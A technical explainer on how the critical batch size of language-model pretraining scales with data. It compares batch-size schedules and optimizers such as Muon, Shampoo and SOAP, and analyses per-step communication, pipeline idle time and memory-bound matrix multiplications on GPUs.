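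> Bcrit = 96.5 × Dmin^0.462

They too found that the amount of training data predicts the critical batch size across model sizes and that the law based on loss does not. The choice of law matters a great deal at the frontier. Instella-MoE, which reached a final loss of about 1.7 after 7.1 trillion tokens, would have a critical batch size of 16 million tokens by the 2020 law, which uses loss, and about 84 million by their law, which uses data. Losses on different text aren't strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain a fivefold gap.

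The exponents 0.47 and 0.462 are strikingly close, but they describe different quantities. Zhang and colleagues measured the 20% overhead against a baseline batch of 256 sequences, which itself used more data than the minimum. Solving their fitted curve for the 20% point gives

> 20% critical batch size = Bcrit ÷ 5 + 1.2 × 256 sequences

The added constant makes up 41% of the total for the smallest model and 12% for the largest, so it slows the growth of the 20% critical batch size. From the top row of the table to the bottom, the data increases 14-fold. The 20% critical batch size increases 3.4-fold, an exponent of 0.46, while the half-efficiency one increases 5.1-fold, an exponent of about 0.6. When converted to the definition that Bergsma and colleagues used, the two studies' results agree less closely than their headline numbers do. Both studies still show the critical batch size growing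 with data, but less than proportionally.

### Measuring it during a run

These laws give one number for a whole run, which assumes that the batch size stays constant. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how the critical batch size changes during the training of OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, two models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public.

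They started several branches with different batch sizes from each of a series of saved checkpoints. If a branch had *k* times the original batch size, they multiplied its learning rate by √*k*, a common rule for Adam. They trained each branch for two billion more tokens. The critical batch size was the largest one whose smoothed loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses at all smaller batch sizes. This procedure assumes that a branch that has caught up after two billion tokens won't fall behind later, but it needs no assumption about curvature or the optimizer.

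The critical batch size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly over roughly the first 50,000 steps, and levelled off near 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens. The two models' curves looked alike, which is further evidence that model size has little effect on the critical batch size.

Merrill and colleagues also computed the simple gradient noise scale at checkpoints of both models. It underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, and for the 7B model the two quantities changed differently over training. In the small language model of 2018, they had differed by a factor of 1.5. A lab that relied on the noise scale for a model like OLMo would choose batches hundreds of times too small.

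### Whether the plateau fits the power law

A plateau within one run can be consistent with growth across runs of different lengths. In an appendix, Merrill and colleagues assume that the best fixed batch size is the average of the critical batch size over the run. Under that assumption, if the critical batch size grows as the square root of the tokens seen so far, the average is two-thirds of the final value and also grows as a square root. If the critical batch size grows logarithmically, so does the average. If it levels off at a batch size of 16.8 million tokens, the average approaches that value but never exceeds it. The team leaves open which of these holds.

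Their measurements on the 1B model are compatible with square-root growth for much of the run. They judged that the critical batch size reached 2,048 sequences by 168 billion tokens and 4,096 by 503 billion. It doubled while the data tripled, close to the 1.7-fold increase that a square-root law predicts. The 7B model is harder to reconcile with the law. Its measured curve is roughly flat between the checkpoints at 72,000 steps and 477,000 steps (the latter at about two trillion tokens), where the law predicts growth by a factor of 2.6.

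The method may be partly responsible for the flatness. The two-billion-token window allows 477 steps with 1,024 sequences per batch, 119 steps with 4,096, and 60 steps with 8,192, the largest batch the team tried. Changing the batch size makes the loss jump temporarily. If recovery takes about the same number of steps at every batch size, the window can end before the loss recovers for the largest batches, however good their gradients are. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that a longer window might give larger values.

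The learning rate also complicates measurements made in the middle of a run. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 122 million to a billion weights at a constant learning rate, with batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. Small batches did better at first, but larger batches later overtook them and reached low losses with less data. The trade-off curve doesn't allow this, and the team concluded that the curve fails during the long constant phase of the learning-rate schedules that many labs now use. They proposed a replacement in which each target loss has a minimum batch size and an optimal one.

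However, Zhou and colleagues used the same learning rate at every batch size, which puts small batches at a disadvantage. Their noisier updates keep the weights higher up the sides of the loss valley, and lowering the learning rate at the end of a run removes much of that disadvantage. In two OLMo 1B runs by Merrill and colleagues, the run with 4,096 sequences per batch was ahead after 608 billion tokens, with a loss of 2.596 against 2.606 for the run with 1,024. After 50 billion more tokens, during which the learning rate fell to zero, the larger-batch run was slightly behind, with 2.551 against 2.549. A larger batch that doesn't appear to raise the loss in the middle of a run may therefore raise it by the end.

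In this case the larger batch raised the loss by only 0.002. For runs of this length, the law from Bergsma and colleagues gives a critical batch size of about 26 million tokens, so the run with 16.8 million tokens per batch should have needed roughly 40% more data than the run with 4.2 million to reach the same loss. By the standard loss formula used earlier, a shortage of that size would raise the loss by about 0.013. This is one pair of runs, with learning rates set by a rule and not tuned, but it suggests that the power law overstates how much extra data large batches need at this scale. The plateau does not help explain the discrepancy, because a fixed batch of 4,096 sequences was above the measured critical batch size for most of the run.

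### Separate terms for batch size and steps

Schaipp approaches the question from the other direction, by fixing the data and predicting the loss. With M tokens per batch and K steps, his law is

> L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and the other capital letters and the exponents are constants to fit. The M term is the penalty for noisy gradients and the K term is the penalty for taking too few steps. With a fixed amount of data, D = M × K, a larger batch reduces one penalty and increases the other. The loss is lowest at

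> optimal batch size = [βB ÷ (γC)]^(1/(β+γ)) × D^(γ/(β+γ))

Fitting the law to 246 combinations of model size, data and batch size gave an optimal batch size of 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens. The researchers who produced those runs found the best batch size in each sweep and fitted a line to the results, which gave 0.58 × D^0.571.

The new law has the advantage that it can also be fitted to runs with poor batch sizes. When Schaipp kept only two randomly chosen batch sizes for each combination of model and data, which left 28% of the runs, the exponent barely changed, at 0.555. The direct method failed on the same reduced data, giving 0.21. Using fewer runs saves substantial compute, since the full set took nearly a million GPU-hours, but each remaining combination still needs a search over learning rates.

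The law also has consequences for the critical batch size. For a fixed target loss, enlarging the batch without limit removes the M term and leaves a minimum number of steps, while adding steps without limit leaves a minimum batch size, similar to the threshold that Zhou and colleagues describe. At the optimal batch size, the ratio between the two penalties is the same for any amount of data. The batch that needs 20% more data than the optimum is therefore a fixed multiple of the optimum and, like it, grows as D^0.566, so the number of steps grows as D^0.434.

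There are reasons to doubt how far this extends. The fitted value of E is about zero, which can't be right, because even a perfect model could not predict every word of human text. The fit also mispredicts the loss for the largest and smallest amounts of data. Published laws for the optimal batch size also differ widely when extrapolated. For training on a trillion tokens, the optimal batch is 4.1 million tokens under Schaipp's law, 2.5 million under the law from Bergsma and colleagues, and 15.5 million under one DeepSeek published in 2024.

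### What this means for the number of steps

If a lab accepts using 20% more data than the minimum, and the batch size it can use (B) grows as D^0.47, where D is the amount of training data, then the number of steps, D ÷ B, grows as D^0.53, or roughly the square root of the data. Training on ten times as much data therefore takes about 3.4 times as many steps.

In Chinchilla-optimal runs, data grows as the square root of total computation, so the number of steps grows only as about the fourth root of computation. A run with 100 times the computation would need about 3.4 times as many steps.

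The table applies the two power laws to larger runs. It uses a fifth of the critical batch size from Bergsma and colleagues to make the two laws comparable. The last column shows the floor that their law implies for an infinitely large batch.

| Tokens | Batch at 20% overhead, Zhang and colleagues | Steps | Batch at 20% overhead, Bergsma and colleagues | Steps | Minimum steps, Bergsma and colleagues |
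|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 7.7 million | 155,000 | 6.8 million | 178,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 trillion | 23 million | 525,000 | 20 million | 614,000 | 102,000 |
| 100 trillion | 68 million | 1.8 million | 57 million | 2.1 million | 353,000 |

The longest baseline run used to fit the law from Zhang and colleagues had about 25 billion tokens, so the three rows extrapolate the law by factors of 40, 400 and 4,000. The agreement between the two laws in the table is only a limited check, because different exponents fit the small runs almost equally well. The minimum number of steps in the first table grew roughly as D^0.4. Continuing that trend from the largest model gives a minimum of a little over 100,000 steps for 100 trillion tokens, less than a third of the figure in the last column. With the exponents from these studies, going from one trillion to 100 trillion tokens multiplies the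 steps by 6 to 12.

If the critical batch size stopped growing entirely, large training runs would take much longer, because the number of steps would grow in direct proportion to the data. With batches of 16.8 million tokens, a run on 100 trillion tokens would need about six million steps. At two seconds per step, that would take 138 days, compared with 41 days for the 1.8 million steps in the table.

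Recent practice is some evidence against a plateau that low. DeepSeek's engineers raised the batch size to 94.4 million tokens while training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. That batch size is more than five times the OLMo plateau, and more than twice the 20% critical batch size that either power law gives for that much data. They may have accepted some waste to finish sooner, or their training method may work with larger batches than the methods in these experiments do.

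## Batch schedules and optimizers that allow larger batches

A lab can reduce the number of training steps without wasting much data by increasing the batch size during the run, as DeepSeek's engineers did, or by switching to an optimizer that makes better use of large batches. In experiments on small and mid-sized models, the best-tested batch schedule cut the number of steps by about a third, and the best-tested optimizer cut it by 10 to 15%.

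### Why a growing batch saves steps

The critical batch size starts near zero and grows during training. If a lab keeps the same batch size throughout, it wastes data early on, when the batch is too large, and takes more steps than necessary later, when a larger batch would need little extra data.

The formulas for a single step show how fast the batch should grow. To make the progress of one noiseless step, a run needs 1 + Bnoise/B steps and B + Bnoise tokens. Suppose a lab is willing to spend *r* extra tokens to save one step. The cheapest batch size is then

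> best B = √(r × Bnoise)

When the noise scale grows 16-fold, the batch should grow only fourfold. Suppose the noise scale is 4 million tokens for the first 100,000 noiseless steps and 64 million for the next 100,000. With a fixed batch of 16 million tokens, the run takes 625,000 steps and 10 trillion tokens. With a batch of 6.4 million tokens in the first part and 25.6 million in the second, it uses the same 10 trillion tokens but takes 512,500 steps, 18% fewer.

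Increasing the batch size during a run can help even if the noise scale stays constant. Later steps can correct the errors that noise causes early in the run, but no steps remain to correct errors made at the end. Labs usually reduce these late errors by lowering the learning rate towards the end, and a larger batch can partly replace that reduction.

### Doubling the batch as the critical size grows

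Merrill and colleagues used their measurements of the critical batch size to design a batch-size schedule. The run starts with a small batch. Whenever the measured critical batch size reaches twice the current batch size, they double the batch size and multiply the learning rate by √2, on top of the run's existing learning-rate schedule.

They tested this on OLMo 1B, starting with 1,024 sequences per batch and doubling at 168 billion and 503 billion tokens. They compared it with the two fixed-batch OLMo 1B runs described earlier, which used the same 658 billion tokens in total. The step counts below are tokens divided by batch size.

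| Sequences per batch | Steps | Final training loss | Loss on benchmark answers, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 157,000 | 2.549 | 1.000 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 89,000 | 2.543 | 1.008 |
| 4,096 | 39,000 | 2.551 | 1.019 |

The run with the growing batch took 43% fewer steps than the run with the small fixed batch and reached a slightly lower training loss, but its model was slightly worse at predicting the correct answers to benchmark questions. Each schedule was run only once, so the small differences in loss and benchmark performance could easily be noise.

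The 43% saving overstates the schedule's own effect, because much of it comes from using a larger batch on average. A fixed batch of about 1,800 sequences would also have taken 89,000 steps, but the experiment did not include one. That fixed batch might have done about as well as the growing one, since the large fixed batch saved 75% of the steps with almost no increase in training loss.

The reduction in steps also depends on the length of the run. This run processed most of its tokens before the second doubling. A four-trillion-token run that doubled its batch size at the same two token counts would process almost 90% of its tokens at the largest batch size and take about 70% fewer steps than with 1,024 sequences per batch throughout.

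### A batch of 25 million tokens

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI later used a longer ramp on a larger model. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 23.1 billion weights, 3.2 billion of them active for each token. They used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and trained on about 2.07 trillion tokens. They increased the batch six times, from about 1 million tokens to 25 million (24 × 2^20). The last three increases came after 409 billion, 777 billion and 1.375 trillion tokens of training.

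For a run of this length, the law from Zhang and colleagues gives a 20% critical batch size of 10.9 million tokens, and a fifth of the critical batch size from Bergsma and colleagues is 9.5 million. The final batch was more than twice either figure. It was also 1.5 times the plateau of 16.8 million tokens that Merrill and colleagues measured on the earlier OLMo models.

However, the laws describe a batch size that stays fixed for the whole run. This run took at least 170,000 steps, so its average batch was at most 12.2 million tokens, close to what both laws predict. But between 409 billion and 1.375 trillion tokens, the batch grew 2.7-fold, faster than the 1.8-fold growth that an exponent of 0.47 would give.

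The run shows that a batch of 25 million tokens is workable late in training, but Tao and colleagues give no fixed-batch run for comparison, so we can't tell from it how much data the large batches wasted.

Tao and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, but they noticed that the loss curve bent visibly downwards at the later increases. A sudden drop like this usually means that the learning rate has become too low for the batch size, so the weights settle towards the floor of the loss valley too early. In other tuning runs, raising the exponent from 0.5 (the square root) to 0.53 removed the bend more reliably, although this makes the learning rate only about 2% higher after the batch size doubles. They present 0.53 as a setting that worked for their models, not as a general law.

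### Replacing learning-rate decay with batch growth

*Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) bases its batch schedule on the learning-rate schedule instead of on measurements of the critical batch size. Lowering the learning rate reduces the effect of gradient noise but also makes each step shorter. Seesaw gets part of the noise reduction from a larger batch, so it can lower the learning rate less and take longer steps.

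With plain gradient descent, two steps at half the learning rate have nearly the same effect as one step at the full rate with twice the batch. Both move the weights equally far along the true gradient and add the same amount of noise. A lab could therefore double the batch wherever it had planned to halve the learning rate.

Adam needs a different balance between cutting the learning rate and increasing the batch because it divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. While noise makes up most of the gradient, doubling the batch reduces that size by a factor of √2, so the useful part of the update becomes √2 times longer at the same learning rate. To compensate, Seesaw doubles the batch and divides the learning rate by √2 wherever the original schedule would halve the learning rate. More generally, if the schedule would divide the learning rate by α, Seesaw divides it by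 √α and multiplies the batch by α.

The batch then grows by the same factor as the original learning rate would have fallen. The number of steps therefore shrinks in proportion to the average of the original learning rate, relative to its peak. For a schedule that follows a quarter of a cosine wave from its peak to zero over *T* steps, that gives

> steps = ∫ cos(πt/2T) dt = 2T/π ≈ 0.637 T

This saves 36.3%. The same reasoning gives a 50% saving for a linear decay to zero, but in both cases the batch would have to grow without limit as the original learning rate approached zero.

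Meterez and colleagues tested Seesaw on models with 150 million, 300 million and 600 million weights, each trained on 20 tokens per weight. They started each model at roughly its 20% critical batch size and tuned the learning rate for the ordinary cosine schedule. Seesaw took about 36% fewer steps, and its final losses were within 0.001 of the ordinary schedule's. According to the trade-off curve, saving as many steps with a larger fixed batch would require about 13% more data.

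The Seesaw paper describes the saving as a 36% reduction in wall-clock time, which assumes that a step takes no longer as the batch grows. When the learning rate in the original schedule would have fallen to a tenth of its peak, Seesaw's batch is ten times its starting size, so the cluster must process ten times as many tokens in the same time per step. In a chip-limited run on a fixed cluster, each step takes longer as the batch grows, and Seesaw saves little or no time.

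Seesaw also stops working above the critical batch size. For a model with 150 million weights and an initial batch of about a million tokens, roughly four times the 20% critical batch size, its final loss was 0.010 higher than the cosine schedule's, and the gap grew with larger batches. Once noise is only a small part of the gradient, enlarging the batch no longer changes the size of Adam's updates much. The weights then bounce across the minimum at a distance set by the learning rate, and only a lower learning rate can bring them closer.

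Meterez and colleagues argue that the rule from Merrill and colleagues will eventually make training unstable. That rule multiplies the learning rate by √2 each time the batch doubles, and Adam's rescaling adds another factor of √2, so the useful part of each step doubles too. Meterez and colleagues found that schedules that let the steps lengthen like this tended to do worse than the baseline. But the OLMo-core run increased its batch 24-fold with the same square-root rule, and the loss did not diverge. The objection may apply to longer ramps, or to runs whose learning rate does not fall during the ramp.

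### The best schedule for a fixed number of steps

Another approach is to fix both the data and the number of steps and look for the batch schedule with the lowest final loss. Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, do this with a formula from convex optimization, the theory of loss surfaces with a single valley. In their formula, the final loss includes a noise penalty that adds up over the run. The contribution from step *t* is proportional to

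> η(t)² ÷ [B(t) × R(t)]

Here η is the learning rate and R is the sum of the learning rates still to come. Noise late in the run is more harmful because R is small by then, leaving little movement to correct it. For a given total number of tokens, the penalty is smallest when

> B(t) is proportional to η(t) ÷ √R(t)

The best batch schedule depends heavily on the learning-rate schedule. If the learning rate is constant, the batch should start at half its average size and grow throughout. If the learning rate is constant for 90% of the run and then falls linearly to zero, the batch should grow from 0.53 to 2.3 times its average size and stay there while the learning rate falls. If the learning rate falls linearly from the start, the batch should not grow.

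Experiments on a model with a billion weights followed this pattern. The best schedule lowered perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 14.6% with a constant learning rate, 2.5% with a late decay, and 0.8% with a cosine decay. Across models of up to seven billion weights, Li and colleagues report compute efficiency gains of 15% for standard networks and 6% for mixture-of-experts networks. The gain may disappear when all training arithmetic is in low precision, which is a concern for labs that use low precision to save time.

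They also tested whether increasing the batch size can replace learning-rate decay. In pairs of runs with the same ratio of learning rate to batch size throughout, lowering the learning rate always gave a lower loss than increasing the batch size, by 0.017 to 0.743. This is evidence against the one-for-one exchange suggested by the argument for plain gradient descent. The experiment did not test Seesaw, which also lowers the learning rate and uses the square-root exchange rate for Adam.

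### How Muon changes the update

AdamW rescales each weight's update separately and takes no account of how the weights are arranged. Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. Any gradient matrix G can be written as

> G = U Σ Vᵀ

U and V describe two sets of perpendicular directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ lists the singular values, which measure how strongly the gradient acts along each pair of directions. In a typical gradient, a few singular values are large and most are small, so a plain gradient step mainly changes the weights in a few directions. Muon drops Σ and uses U Vᵀ, which acts equally strongly in every direction and is orthogonal if it is square.

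Computing U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with matrix multiplications, which AI chips do very quickly. It first scales the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1, then applies the same formula five times. Each round changes every singular value *s* to

> 3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

Successive steps change a singular value of 0.1 to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71. Values of 1 and 0.01 both end at about 0.70, so directions that differed in strength by a factor of 100 become nearly equal. Muon applies these steps to a running average of recent gradients, and AdamW updates the embeddings and other weights outside the main matrices.

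### Tokens saved at each batch size

Shah, Polloreno and colleagues at Essential AI compared Muon with AdamW in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025). They trained models of 100 million to four billion weights on web text and Python code, with batches of up to 16 million tokens. For each target loss and batch size, they divided the number of tokens AdamW needed by the number Muon needed.

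Muon needed 10 to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW, and this advantage did not shrink as the batch grew. For a model with a billion weights, the ratio of AdamW's tokens to Muon's generally rose with batch size at higher target losses and did not fall at lower ones. Since both optimizers need more tokens when batches are large, the number of tokens saved grew with the batch. The saving hardly depended on model size. To reach a loss of 3.2, models with one, two and four billion weights all needed about two billion more tokens with AdamW than with Muon.

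The team measured this ratio because it distrusted the usual way of comparing optimizers. Researchers often plot the number of steps against batch size on logarithmic axes. The plot is a straight line with a slope of −1 as long as doubling the batch halves the steps. Researchers then look for a kink where the line flattens, and call the batch size at that point the critical batch size.

Shah and colleagues found that many of their curves had no clear kink, or had several, especially at low target losses. A kink also means little unless the slope before it is −1, because a shallower slope means larger batches were already wasting data before the kink. The trade-off curve is another reason for doubt, since it bends gradually and has no kink.

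They also considered defining the critical batch size as the largest batch size that still needs the fewest tokens. This is always well defined, but a tiny amount of noise can change it greatly, and it doesn't show what happens at larger batch sizes. At a loss of 3.25 on web text, it was 3.5 million tokens for both AdamW and Muon. Above that size, AdamW's token use rose much faster than Muon's, a difference that comparing the two critical batch sizes would not have shown.

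### Fewer tokens, larger batches or fewer steps

An optimizer can reduce the tokens needed at every batch size, raise the critical batch size, or lower the minimum number of steps. These gains are easy to confuse because the critical batch size is the minimum number of tokens divided by the minimum number of steps (Dmin ÷ Smin). The table applies the trade-off curve to the earlier example, a run that needs at least 10 trillion tokens and at least 200,000 steps.

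| Effect of a new optimizer | Minimum tokens | Minimum steps | Critical batch size | Steps with batches of 50 million | Steps with batches of 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 trillion | 200,000 | 50 million | 400,000 | 220,000 |
| 12% fewer tokens at every batch size | 8.8 trillion | 176,000 | 50 million | 352,000 | 194,000 |
| Half the minimum steps | 10 trillion | 100,000 | 100 million | 300,000 | 120,000 |
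| Twice the minimum tokens | 20 trillion | 200,000 | 100 million | 600,000 | 240,000 |

The optimizer in the second row needs 12% fewer steps at any batch size but leaves the critical batch size unchanged. The one in the last row doubles the critical batch size, but only by wasting data when batches are small, so it is worse than the original at every batch size. The minimum number of steps matters most to a lab that wants to finish training quickly.

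The token ratio helps distinguish these cases. On the trade-off curve, a run needs Dmin + B × Smin tokens. The ratio for two optimizers approaches the ratio of their minimum tokens at small batch sizes and the ratio of their minimum steps at very large ones. If the ratio stays constant as batch size grows, Muon lowers both minimums by the same proportion and leaves the critical batch size unchanged. If the ratio rises, Muon lowers the minimum steps proportionally more than the minimum tokens, which raises the critical batch size.

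Shah and colleagues didn't measure the minimum number of steps (Smin), but their largest batches were roughly two to three times the half-efficiency critical batch size that the published laws give for runs of 25 to 50 billion tokens. At those sizes, the B × Smin term accounts for most of the tokens, so the results are fairly good evidence that Muon lowers Smin by at least 10%, but no evidence that Muon halves it.

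### The best optimizer at each batch size

Shampoo and SOAP are closely related to Muon. Shampoo multiplies the gradient matrix on both sides by matrices that even out its singular values, computed from running averages over many batches. SOAP uses similar averages to find a better set of axes and then runs Adam along them. If the averages contained only the current batch, both would give the same update as Muon.

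In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) compared all three with Adam and with Lion, an optimizer that uses only the signs of its updates. They trained a small language model on about 1.7 billion tokens with batches of 128,000, 512,000, one million and two million tokens. They tuned each optimizer separately at each batch size, adjusting one setting at a time. Earlier benchmarks had usually ranked optimizers at a single batch size.

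SOAP had the lowest loss at the three smaller batch sizes, by up to 0.012. With batches of two million tokens, it fell to third, 0.021 behind first-place Shampoo. Muon beat Shampoo by 0.0035 at 512,000 tokens but trailed it by 0.0037 at two million. When the team replaced weight decay with a method that keeps the size of each matrix fixed, SOAP again lost its lead to Shampoo at the largest batch size.

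Zhang and colleagues measured a half-efficiency critical batch size of about 1.1 million tokens for a run of 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP therefore did better than Shampoo up to roughly the critical batch size, and worse beyond it. If this holds in larger runs, SOAP would suit a lab that wants to use less data, and Shampoo would suit one willing to use more data to finish sooner. But the runs with the largest batches lasted only about 800 steps, and every run used the same number of tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how many steps each optimizer would need to reach a given loss.

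Dang and colleagues explain the reversal with a quadratic loss whose directions differ in curvature and noise. Plain gradient descent moves slowly along flat directions. Newton's method divides each step by the curvature, so it moves equally fast in every direction, but this amplifies the noise in flat ones. The extra noise can outweigh the extra speed when batches are small, but speed matters more with large batches because there is less noise and fewer steps are available. The team proved that the ranking of the two methods can reverse this way even when both have the best possible settings.

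In a further experiment, the team traced much of the harm from large batches in a real model to a small number of sharply curved directions. At several points in a Muon run, they raised the batch from 128,000 to two million tokens and the learning rate by the square root of that increase, and the loss rose relative to the original run. When they kept small-batch updates in only the 768 most sharply curved directions, out of about 85 million, 35 to 59.5% of this gap disappeared over the next 8% of training. Doing the same for 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%. This method saves no steps itself, because it still makes every small-batch update in those directions. But the result suggests that an optimizer that handled a few sharp directions better could use much larger batches.

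In the same study, Dang and colleagues tried 216 rules for adjusting Muon's settings as the batch grows, and the results cast doubt on simple rules for changing the batch during a run. Raising the learning rates with the square root of the batch size worked best for batches of 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. For one and two million, leaving the learning rates unchanged and increasing the weight decay in proportion to the batch worked better. If Muon saved 12% of the steps that remained after Seesaw's 36% saving, a run would need 44% fewer steps. But Meterez and colleagues derived and tested Seesaw for Adam, and its exchange rate between learning rate and batch size may be wrong for Muon.

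### The extra time per step

A better optimizer shortens a run only if it doesn't lengthen each step too much. AdamW adds negligible arithmetic, at roughly a dozen operations per weight per step, while the forward and backward passes take six per weight for every token in the batch.

Muon does more work. For a square matrix with *m* rows, each of its five rounds needs three matrix multiplications of 2m³ operations, which makes 30m³ in total. Training that matrix on a batch of B tokens takes 6m²B operations, so the extra work is

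> 30m³ ÷ 6m²B = 5m ÷ B

For a matrix with 8,192 rows, this extra share is 3.9% with a batch of one million tokens and 0.24% with 16.8 million. The share is larger in mixture-of-experts models because each expert processes only some of the tokens. In a layer that sends each token to six of 384 experts, it is 64 times as large for an expert's matrix as for a matrix of the same size that processes every token.

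These percentages assume that the cluster does the work only once. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second needs about 0.04 seconds to process one matrix with 8,192 rows. A model with a trillion weights has about 15,000 matrices of that size. If each copy of the model occupies 1,000 chips and every copy repeats the work, each chip handles 15 matrices and adds 0.6 seconds to the step. Adding copies does not reduce this time. Engineers can reduce it by dividing the matrices among the copies, but that requires more communication.

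A 12% reduction in steps saves time only if each step becomes less than about 14% longer, so adding 0.6 seconds to a 2.5-second step would more than cancel Muon's advantage. Shah and colleagues found that even a simple implementation of Muon reached its target losses in fewer hours than AdamW, but their timing comparison used at most 128 chips.

For an m × m matrix, Shampoo's routine multiplications take about 8m³ operations and SOAP's about 12m³, less than Muon's 30m³. However, Shampoo also needs the inverse fourth roots of two matrices, and SOAP needs their eigenvectors, the axes along which it runs Adam. Chips compute these much less efficiently than multiplications. A lab can save time by recomputing them only every few steps, but the updates then rely on older statistics. Dang and colleagues ranked the optimizers by loss after equal numbers of tokens, so Shampoo's lead of 0.0037 over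 Muon at the largest batch size does not reflect the time these computations take.

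## Data movement and latency within a training step

Once a lab has chosen its data, batch size and optimizer, the number of steps is fixed, and the run can finish sooner only if each step gets shorter. Adding chips shortens a step by dividing the arithmetic among them. But the chips also have to fetch numbers from memory and exchange results with each other, and this takes up a growing share of the step as each chip has less arithmetic to do.

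### One step through the cluster

A GPU keeps weights in its main memory, a set of memory chips beside the processor. To run one layer, it reads the weights and the incoming data from main memory, multiplies the two matrices, and writes the result back. The next multiplication often has to wait while GPUs exchange partial sums in tensor parallelism, tokens in expert parallelism, or a stage's results in pipeline parallelism.

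The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse. Each matrix now takes two multiplications, one for the gradient of its weights and one for the gradient of its inputs, which is needed to compute the gradients in the preceding layer. The copies of the model then combine their gradients, usually with a method called all-reduce. Each copy sums the gradients from all the copies for its own share of the weights, and the copies then exchange the finished shares. In total, each copy receives about two numbers per weight. For a trillion weights at two bytes per number, that is 4 terabytes a step. If a copy occupies 1,000 GPUs that each receive 50 gigabytes a second, the exchange takes 0.08 seconds, and adding more copies does not shorten it.

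Even a small run involves many messages between GPUs. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) simulates one training step of Llama 8B on 16 GPUs. Each GPU takes part in 202 group exchanges during the step, which lasts about 0.84 seconds.

When each chip has plenty of tokens to process, arithmetic takes most of the time, partly because GPUs can move data while they calculate. *MLSYSIM* (2026) models a training step for a network with 70 billion weights, using 512 H100 GPUs and a batch of four million tokens. The arithmetic takes 8.3 seconds, reading the weights takes 5.2 milliseconds, and communication that the GPUs cannot overlap with arithmetic takes 103 milliseconds.

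Other set-ups lose much more time to communication between GPUs. In *SCAPE* (2026), pretraining a model with 500 million weights took 2.47 days when the GPUs exchanged full gradients. Exchanging only about a tenth of the gradient cut this to 1.59 days, with the same loss on held-out text, so the full exchange must have delayed the original run by more than a third of its total time.

### Idle time in the pipeline

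Pipeline parallelism adds waiting time of its own. If the pipeline has *p* stages and the program cuts the batch into *m* pieces, the last stage waits *p* − 1 turns for the first piece to arrive and then has *m* turns of work. The backward pass is the same in reverse. The share of time that GPUs spend idle, known as the pipeline bubble, is therefore

> (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m)

With 16 pipeline stages, GPUs are idle 48% of the time when the batch is split into 16 pieces and 19% when it is split into 64. At a fixed batch size, however, using more pieces makes each one smaller.

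*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes two schedules that reduce the idle time. One is interleaving, in which each GPU holds several separate groups of layers instead of one continuous block, so every piece passes through the pipeline *i* times. This replaces *m* in the denominator with *i* × *m*, as long as there are at least as many pieces as stages. Four passes would cut the idle share from 19% to 5.5% but require about four times as many transfers between stages.

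In the other schedule, a GPU puts off calculating its weight gradients until it would otherwise be idle. It can do this because earlier stages are waiting only for the gradients of the data passed between layers. This can eliminate the bubble if the batch has at least 2*p* − 1 pieces, but it takes about twice as much memory as interleaving.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) breaks down the training step time of a mixture-of-experts model that DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800 GPUs. Each step took 19.9 seconds, including 2.06 seconds (10%) of pipeline idle time and 0.29 seconds to update the weights.

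### Why small matrices are slow

Multiplying two *d* × *d* matrices takes about 2*d*³ operations. The GPU reads both matrices and writes the result, so it moves 3*d*² numbers. Halving *d* cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the data movement by only a factor of four, so below some value of *d* the GPU spends longer moving data than calculating.

At 8-bit precision, an H100 can perform 2 × 10^15 operations a second and move 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second to and from its main memory. At these speeds, the operations and the data movement take the same time when *d* is about 896.

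| Width *d* | Arithmetic time | Memory time |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 550 microseconds | 60 microseconds |
| 4,096 | 69 | 15 |
| 896 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 256 | 0.017 | 0.059 |

The multiplications in the last two rows would take longer than shown. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication on an A100, however small, because starting and finishing the operation takes time. They report that other GPUs are similar. On an H100, that overhead exceeds the arithmetic time for square matrices smaller than about 1,650 by 1,650.

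The matrices used in training are rarely square. A GPU typically multiplies a wide block of weights by the data for a small number of tokens, and that number shrinks when a lab adds more copies of the model. After processing each piece of the batch, the GPU also has to read its running total of the weight gradients and write it back. At 16-bit precision, an H100 needs around 600 tokens per piece to keep this reading and writing from taking longer than the arithmetic, however wide the block of weights is.

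Suppose a lab divides a batch of four million tokens among 100 copies of a model and cuts each share into 64 pieces. Each piece has 625 tokens, which is just enough to keep the GPUs busy. With 1,000 copies, each piece has about 62 tokens, and the GPUs spend most of their time waiting for memory.

Mixture-of-experts models run into this sooner. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) points out that when each token goes to eight of 256 experts, each expert processes only about 3% of the batch. An expert would get about 20 tokens from a 625-token piece of the batch, unless many GPUs pool their tokens.

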